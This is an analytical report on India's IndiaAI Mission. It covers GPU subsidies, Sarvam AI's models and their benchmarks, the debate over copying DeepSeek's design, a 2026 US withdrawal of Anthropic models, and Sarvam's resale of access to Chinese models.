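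At Rs 92 an hour, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost about Rs 26 crore, or $3 million. The compute budget could pay for many such runs, though doing one well also takes knowledge that the budget cannot buy.

The call for proposals asked for models trained on Indian data and offered grants, computing credits and investment in return for shares. The ministry had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. On 26 April it chose Sarvam AI to build an open model with 120 billion parameters, and a month later it added three more companies, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Soket AI was to build another 120-billion-parameter model, Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter model for generating speech, and Gnani AI a smaller voice model. Vaishnaw told the teams to aim for the world's top five in their fields.

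Sarvam received 4,096 H100s. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported a bill of Rs 246.71 crore and a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore. The bill is almost exactly what 4,096 chips would cost for 180 days at Rs 139 an hour, the lowest six-month bid in January. It bought about 17.7 million GPU-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported using for V3.

The share of the builders' costs that the government pays is less clear. The same article cited an unnamed source as saying that builders of foundation models get a 100% subsidy. Sarvam's figures come to exactly 40%. *India AI Stack* (2026), which the government's Press Information Bureau published in February, said that grants and equity together support up to 25% of computing costs. Sarvam's figures are the most convincing of the three because they fit the published prices.

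In return, Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that converts into shares. The government expected these to become a 1–2% stake in a company worth about $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. On paper, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million. The builders keep the intellectual property in their models.

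### Sarvam-M and the 334 downloads

On 23 May 2025, four weeks after its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model for ten Indian languages. Sarvam had made it by further training the open-weight Mistral Small. It was separate from the model the government had ordered.

Deedy Das, an Indian-origin investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the response "embarrassing". He wrote that nobody was asking for "a marginally improved 24B Indic language model". StartupTalky reports 334 downloads of Sarvam-M in the first two days, while Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* quotes Das as saying 23. Das contrasted this with Dia, a speech model by two Korean students, which had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Dia's average daily downloads were about 40 times Sarvam-M's, even using the higher count for Sarvam-M.

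Sarvam's defenders replied that downloads were the wrong measure. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the model an "important stepping stone" towards sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without another country's permission. A colleague posted examples of the model answering questions in Hindi from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. Others said that learning the process was what mattered, or that the team had done well despite having few chips and little Indian-language text.

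The defence is partly right. Many more people can run Dia at home because it has only 1.6 billion parameters, and the speech it generates is fun to share. Downloads also don't count people who use a model through an app or a company's servers. But Sarvam had published its model for developers to download, and very few did so at first.

Sarvam said Sarvam-M matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.3, almost three times its size, and Google's Gemma 3 on many tests, especially in Indian languages. Those comparisons do not show whether Sarvam's improvement was marginal, because Mistral Small, the model it started from, was already strong. Sarvam-M was about 1% less accurate than Mistral Small on English general knowledge. OpenHathi had also become slightly worse at English as it improved in Hindi. That trade-off is reasonable for Indian users, but it is little evidence of whether Sarvam could train a good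 model from scratch, which the government was paying it to do.

### Who got the computing

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the Mission had selected 20 model proposals, supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The GPU-hours figure must leave out at least much of Sarvam's allocation, which alone was nearly twice as large, and it probably leaves out the other model builders' allocations too. It therefore cannot be used to work out how much computing the Mission's models took or what an average GPU-hour cost the public.

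ThePrint, an Indian news site, analysed 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October 2026. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, summarises the results. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for Rs 1,058 crore of the Rs 1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Government bodies got 12.5%, researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, and everybody else got less than 4%.

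Nilekani had advised India to spend on computing instead of on "one more LLM". The Mission did spend on computing, but it did so to let companies build LLMs.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that building models is a legitimate priority, but argue that a committee picking a few champions will not create an industry. They would prefer many small experiments, even though most would fail. They also cite researchers who received a subsidy of only Rs 18, the price of a packet of biscuits. That is 40% of Rs 45, the lowest hourly bid for an L4, one of the cheapest chips on offer. The researchers may have requested only one hour, or the portal may have recorded an hourly rate as a total, so the example is weaker than it sounds.

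The 0.8% share is also less damning than it looks, because pre-training a large model takes far more computing than most academic work. If the subsidy covered the usual 40% of the cost, the researchers' Rs 10 crore would support about 1.7 million H100-hours, more hours than BLOOM's final training run took on slower chips. But they would have to find the other Rs 15 crore themselves, which is much easier for a well-funded start-up than for a university department.

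In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY defended concentrating GPUs because "scale compounds disproportionately in the world of frontier models". This is a good reason to give a few teams thousands of chips each, since splitting 4,096 GPUs among 500 teams would produce no large model, but it doesn't justify leaving other chips idle. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times cited an official letter showing that cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the Mission had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418.

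Some of the missing chips may not have been installed, since Outlook Business reported at one point that only about 17,374 of the 34,333 on offer were in place. Experts interviewed by Singh also criticised the seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt a fine-tuning run, and said many of the chips were better suited to inference (running finished models) than to training frontier models. By October 2026 the cloud companies were likely to offer capacity to foreign customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

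The government has also spent much more slowly than it planned. It cut the Mission's budget for 2025–26 from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for the following year, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore. Together with the Rs 19 crore spent in 2024–25, these amounts come to about 18% of the five-year total over three years. Takshashila describes more than Rs 1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed" by February 2026. That can hardly be right, because the agency running the Mission had received only Rs 401 crore by then. Most of the subsidy had presumably been promised but not yet paid.

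### Chips or data

The IndiaAI Mission budgets Rs 23 for computing for every rupee it budgets for datasets. The physicist Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that additional money should go to data. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it, and today's chips will be obsolete within a decade. Good Indian-language data is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy rules are making collection harder, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Sahdev wants the Mission to pay people to record these languages and to digitise court records, radio archives and university theses.

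Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, made a similar point to Singh. "50,000 H100s will not save you", he said, if there is too little Indian-language text to train on. Altman's estimate that costs fall tenfold each year also supports Sahdev, since a good enough model would be far cheaper to train in two years.

The point about scrap is weaker, because the Mission mostly rents its chips, so the cloud companies bear the loss as the chips age. The budget ratio is also weak evidence by itself. Recording speech may cost less than training models, and Sahdev doesn't estimate what a proper collection would cost.

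The government justifies subsidised computing by arguing that a few companies and countries control the best hardware, and that most Indian teams could not otherwise afford it. "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few," Vaishnaw said in May 2025. Giving 83% of the subsidy to a handful of builders is somewhat at odds with that principle, but the point about affordability is sound. Indian AI start-ups raised about $780 million from venture investors in 2024, compared with $97 billion in the United States. The subsidy committed to the builders equals roughly a sixth of that Indian total.

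The choice depends on what India wants from the programme. Public recordings of languages such as Bhojpuri may be the surest way to give their speakers better AI. Foreign developers could also use the recordings, so releasing them would do little to reduce India's dependence on those developers. Subsidised chips might reduce that dependence if the companies that receive them can build models that people want to use.

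## Models trained from scratch and the sale of access to Chinese ones, 2026

In February 2026 Sarvam unveiled two large language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at a government AI summit in New Delhi. Sarvam had trained both from scratch with computing from the IndiaAI Mission, and in March it let anyone download them. They were the first Indian models comparable in quality to strong foreign models of similar size.

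### What Sarvam built

Both models are mixtures of experts, like DeepSeek-V3. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* explains that each has 128 "experts", small networks, and a router that divides the work among them. In the larger model, the router picks eight experts for each token, and another expert processes every token, according to NVIDIA, which supplied training software. About 10.3 billion parameters are therefore active per token, according to *Sarvam 105b*, a guide by the cloud company Vultr. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that the larger model can take in 128,000 tokens at once and that Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, provided the infrastructure.

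If only active parameters count, the formula used for GPT-3 gives these estimates:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
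| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Sarvam's two training runs together used about a third of the computing that $10 million would have rented in June 2023. The runs would need about 800,000 GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips. Those hours would cost Rs 11 crore, or about $1.3 million, at the Rs 139 an hour that Sarvam's bill implies.

It is also less than 5% of the 17.7 million GPU-hours that the Mission allocated to Sarvam. Sarvam's chips may have run at only half DeepSeek's speed, and the company also needed computing for experiments, generating training text, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training program rewards good answers. But even at half speed, and with the highest ratio of total to final-run computing that Cottier and colleagues found, most of the allocation would be left over.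 Some of the remainder has presumably gone towards the much larger model that Sarvam plans.

### How good the models are

Sarvam compared its larger model with three foreign open-weight models that came out between July and September 2025, about half a year earlier. GPT-OSS-120B is OpenAI's, and the other two are Chinese. These are six of the 14 general tests, with scores in per cent:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-Next-80B |
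|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.6 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| Arena Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 71.0 | 88.5 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks using tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |

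Sarvam 105B did well over the full set of tests, beating GLM-4.5-Air on 13 and Qwen3-Next on 12. It lost to GPT-OSS-120B on eight of the 13 tests with scores for both, so OpenAI was already giving away a slightly better general model than the best one India had built. Sarvam's model was weakest at fixing software, a task many businesses pay AI companies to do.

Sarvam also compared the model with some larger or closed ones. It beat DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 on five of nine tests and lost to OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, on six of nine. None of the competing models was new by February 2026. Sarvam had access to Google's Gemini 3, which it used to grade answers in another test, but its table includes the older Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. Sarvam argues that the newest models had far larger budgets and that comparisons make more sense between models of similar scale. That is a fair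 way to judge the engineers' work, but a customer choosing a model has no reason to make the same allowance.

Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and presented each in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in messages. Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. The smaller model won 89% on average and 87% in those subjects.

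Those margins are too wide to dismiss, and the tests sensibly include Hindi written in Latin letters, which most foreign tests omit. But a model can win on fluency or script without knowing more, and translated English prompts may differ from what Indians ask. Sarvam also ran the general tests itself, and its report contains at least one error. The text lists the 30B model's AIME 25 score as 88.3%, which is the 105B model's score, while the table lists it as 80.0%.

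Few people have downloaded the smaller model from AIKosh, the government's AI library, where Sarvam AI's page showed 221 downloads in early December 2026. But most developers get open models from the American site Hugging Face, and Sarvam uses both models in its own products.

### The "DeepSeek clone" charge

Some critics called the 105B model a DeepSeek clone, and Sarvam did borrow from DeepSeek's design. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token, which can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek invented a way to compress this information, called multi-head latent attention, and NVIDIA describes the version in Sarvam's larger model as "similar to DeepSeek-V3". Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B-FP8* lists the same sizes as DeepSeek-V3 for the vectors that attention compares (192 numbers) and combines (128 numbers). Sarvam's method of spreading tokens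 evenly among the experts also follows DeepSeek's.

But copying a published design is normal in AI. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, based its Kimi K2 on the same DeepSeek design. A design specifies how a model's parameters are arranged, but finding good values for them is the expensive part. Copying DeepSeek's parameter values would have been serious, because Sarvam had told the government it would train from scratch.

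The models' shapes are strong evidence that Sarvam did not copy DeepSeek-V3's trained values. Sarvam 105B has 32 layers and represents each token internally as 4,096 numbers, while DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and uses 7,168 numbers, so its values would not fit. Developers can cut a large model down and retrain it, but nothing in the evidence suggests that Sarvam did. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model by another Indian team, also classes both Sarvam models as trained from scratch, though it probably relies on Sarvam's description.

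A third way to borrow is distillation, or training on another model's output. Sarvam says it produced the answers for fine-tuning internally. It also says it invested heavily in machine-written text for pre-training, but it doesn't name the models that generated that text. If some were foreign, Sarvam 105B would still be trained from scratch in the usual sense, but it would have relied more on foreign laboratories than the phrase suggests.

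### Other models from the Mission

BharatGen, Gnani and Soket also launched models at the February summit, according to Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages*. BharatGen is a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, and covers English and India's 22 officially recognised languages, as *Agaram 2.5B* reports.

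In June the Mission launched Varya, which News On AIR's *Video Story Generating Indigenous AI Model Varya launched* (2026) describes as a distilled video model. Two more releases followed in early November. According to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), Soket's EKA-1 is a language model for mathematics, code and multi-step tasks, and two small Dhīr models from the start-up ZenteiQ can run offline on a phone.

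Chariot-1, launched on 26 November, has more to offer as research. It comes in three sizes, the largest with 10.7 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). Indian scripts write many of the same sounds with different characters, so the developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. What the model learns from a word in one script can then help it with a related word in another. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a gain of 5% to 8% on Indian languages for the same amount of computing, and up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer. A token saving that large can hardly apply to ordinary Hindi in GPT-4o, whose tokenizer had already removed most of the extra tokens Hindi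 used to need.

Foreign companies were working on the same languages with more computing power. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA machine-translated English documents to produce about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, and further pre-trained its open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super on a mixture of such text and natural Indian writing. The translated text alone is larger than Krutrim-1's entire training set. Indian companies can download the model, which makes it harder to argue that India must build its own models to have good ones in its own languages.

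### What happened when Washington switched off two models

The argument about control became much stronger on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Any Indian company that had built a product on either model lost access to it for 19 days, even if it had paid.

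Indian advocates of building domestic models had warned that foreign suppliers could raise prices. Now they could point to a foreign government cutting off access altogether. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, distinguishes between having access to a model and owning it. A supplier or its government can cut off a customer who pays by the token, but an owner can keep running the model whatever happens abroad.

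The reply to the warning about prices also applies here, since neither Washington nor Beijing can delete an open-weight model from a server in Bangalore. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For most businesses, a model that nobody can take away is worth a three-month delay.

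This reply holds almost completely for the June episode. It works less well for a slower cutoff, in which Chinese companies stop publishing their best models and India's copies gradually go out of date. India would then need people who can train large models. They would probably start from the last good Chinese model instead of a weaker Indian one, so their skills are better insurance than the models they have trained so far. Downloaded models and models made in India both need chips, which Washington can also restrict.

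The Indian government seems to have sided with Kumar, at least for sensitive work. It may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would protect them from a foreign order, but it could leave them with weaker tools than a downloaded model.

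Altman praised India's progress in AI in 2026, and OpenAI formed a partnership with Tata, one of India's largest business groups, that includes data-centre capacity in the country. This may give Indian customers faster service and keep their data in India. The partnership would not have helped them in a case like Anthropic's, because OpenAI does not release the parameters of its best models and must obey American orders wherever the servers are.

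### Token Factory

On 17 November 2026, Business Standard reported a warning from Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, under the headline *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Sarvam began selling access to foreign AI models that same week.

The new service, Token Factory, lets businesses send requests to various models running on GPUs in India and pay by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam 105B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemma 4, among others. Sarvam's software stores parts of earlier prompts so the chips don't have to process them again, and manages the flow of requests to keep costs down.

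Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported that the reaction online was hostile because Sarvam had been the leading symbol of India's wish for AI independence. The models' Chinese origin made the reaction worse, since India had banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash with China in 2020. The more serious charge was that Sarvam had taken public support to build Indian models and then started selling Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan called the question legitimate and said that recipients of such support must answer for the capabilities they were meant to develop, though they put more of the blame on government policy.

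Kumar replied that Sarvam had used the subsidised GPUs to train Sarvam 105B, and ran Token Factory on chips it had "privately procured, without any government support". The subsidy had gone to the cloud providers, not to Sarvam, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). Kumar added that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them.

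The point about who received the money is weak, because a discount on a company's bill helps the company no matter who receives the payment. Lower training costs also leave more private money for other things, including the GPUs behind Token Factory. But the discount of about $11 million was small compared with what investors had given Sarvam, so it probably did not pay for much of the new business.

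On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics and information technology ministry, said the government did "not see any misuse" of the Mission's support. He said AI companies needed revenue and several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services. Government departments used open-weight models themselves because this kept data in the country. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as basing the finding on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience. That is less than an audit, although nobody has produced evidence that subsidised chips ran the service.

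American companies also use Chinese models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November that Airbnb uses a customised Chinese model on American servers to handle about 80,000 conversations a day, and that Cursor, a coding company, built its main model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, adds that Cursor's developer plans to explore dropping such models because of "geopolitical risk". However, Airbnb and Cursor had less to explain because they had not presented themselves as their country's route to AI independence.

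Whether Token Factory counts as sovereign AI depends on which part of the definition matters, because Indians can run these models without anyone's permission but did not build them. The service keeps customers' requests off servers in China, but an Indian provider can leak data too. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets sell prompts and answers taken from AI providers for around $1,000 per terabyte, and that some of this data reveals the internal addresses of banking systems. They also report that India has no mature security standard for such providers.

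Token Factory also offers Sarvam 105B alongside much stronger models. Customers who want fluent Odia at a low price may choose it, while those who want help with software will probably choose a Chinese model. Sarvam will earn money from both.

### The trillion-parameter plan

Krishnan said the government was still supporting Sarvam as it worked towards a trillion-parameter model. That model had not appeared by the end of November 2026, and the largest Sarvam model on Token Factory was still the 105B.

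Sarvam can probably afford to train it. By June 2026 the company had raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, less than the $300 million round that Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* described. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's. At the speed and price used above, a similar run would cost Sarvam about Rs 34 crore, or $4 million, and its original allocation of GPU-hours would cover seven such runs. Experiments and reinforcement learning could raise the cost several times, and Sarvam would still have enough money.

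But a trillion parameters alone will not put Sarvam at the frontier, since Moonshot AI gave away a model of that size in 2025 and has since replaced it with better ones. The leading companies also have far more money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to a Business Standard headline. That is about 350 times what Sarvam had raised and nearly 70 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

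Sarvam's own scores suggest that its 105B model, its best public model in December 2026, is about level with o4-mini or slightly worse. OpenAI released o4-mini, a small model, 20 months earlier and had stronger models even then, so Sarvam is probably more than 20 months behind the frontier, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sarvam's larger model could narrow the gap considerably if it comes out soon and is good.
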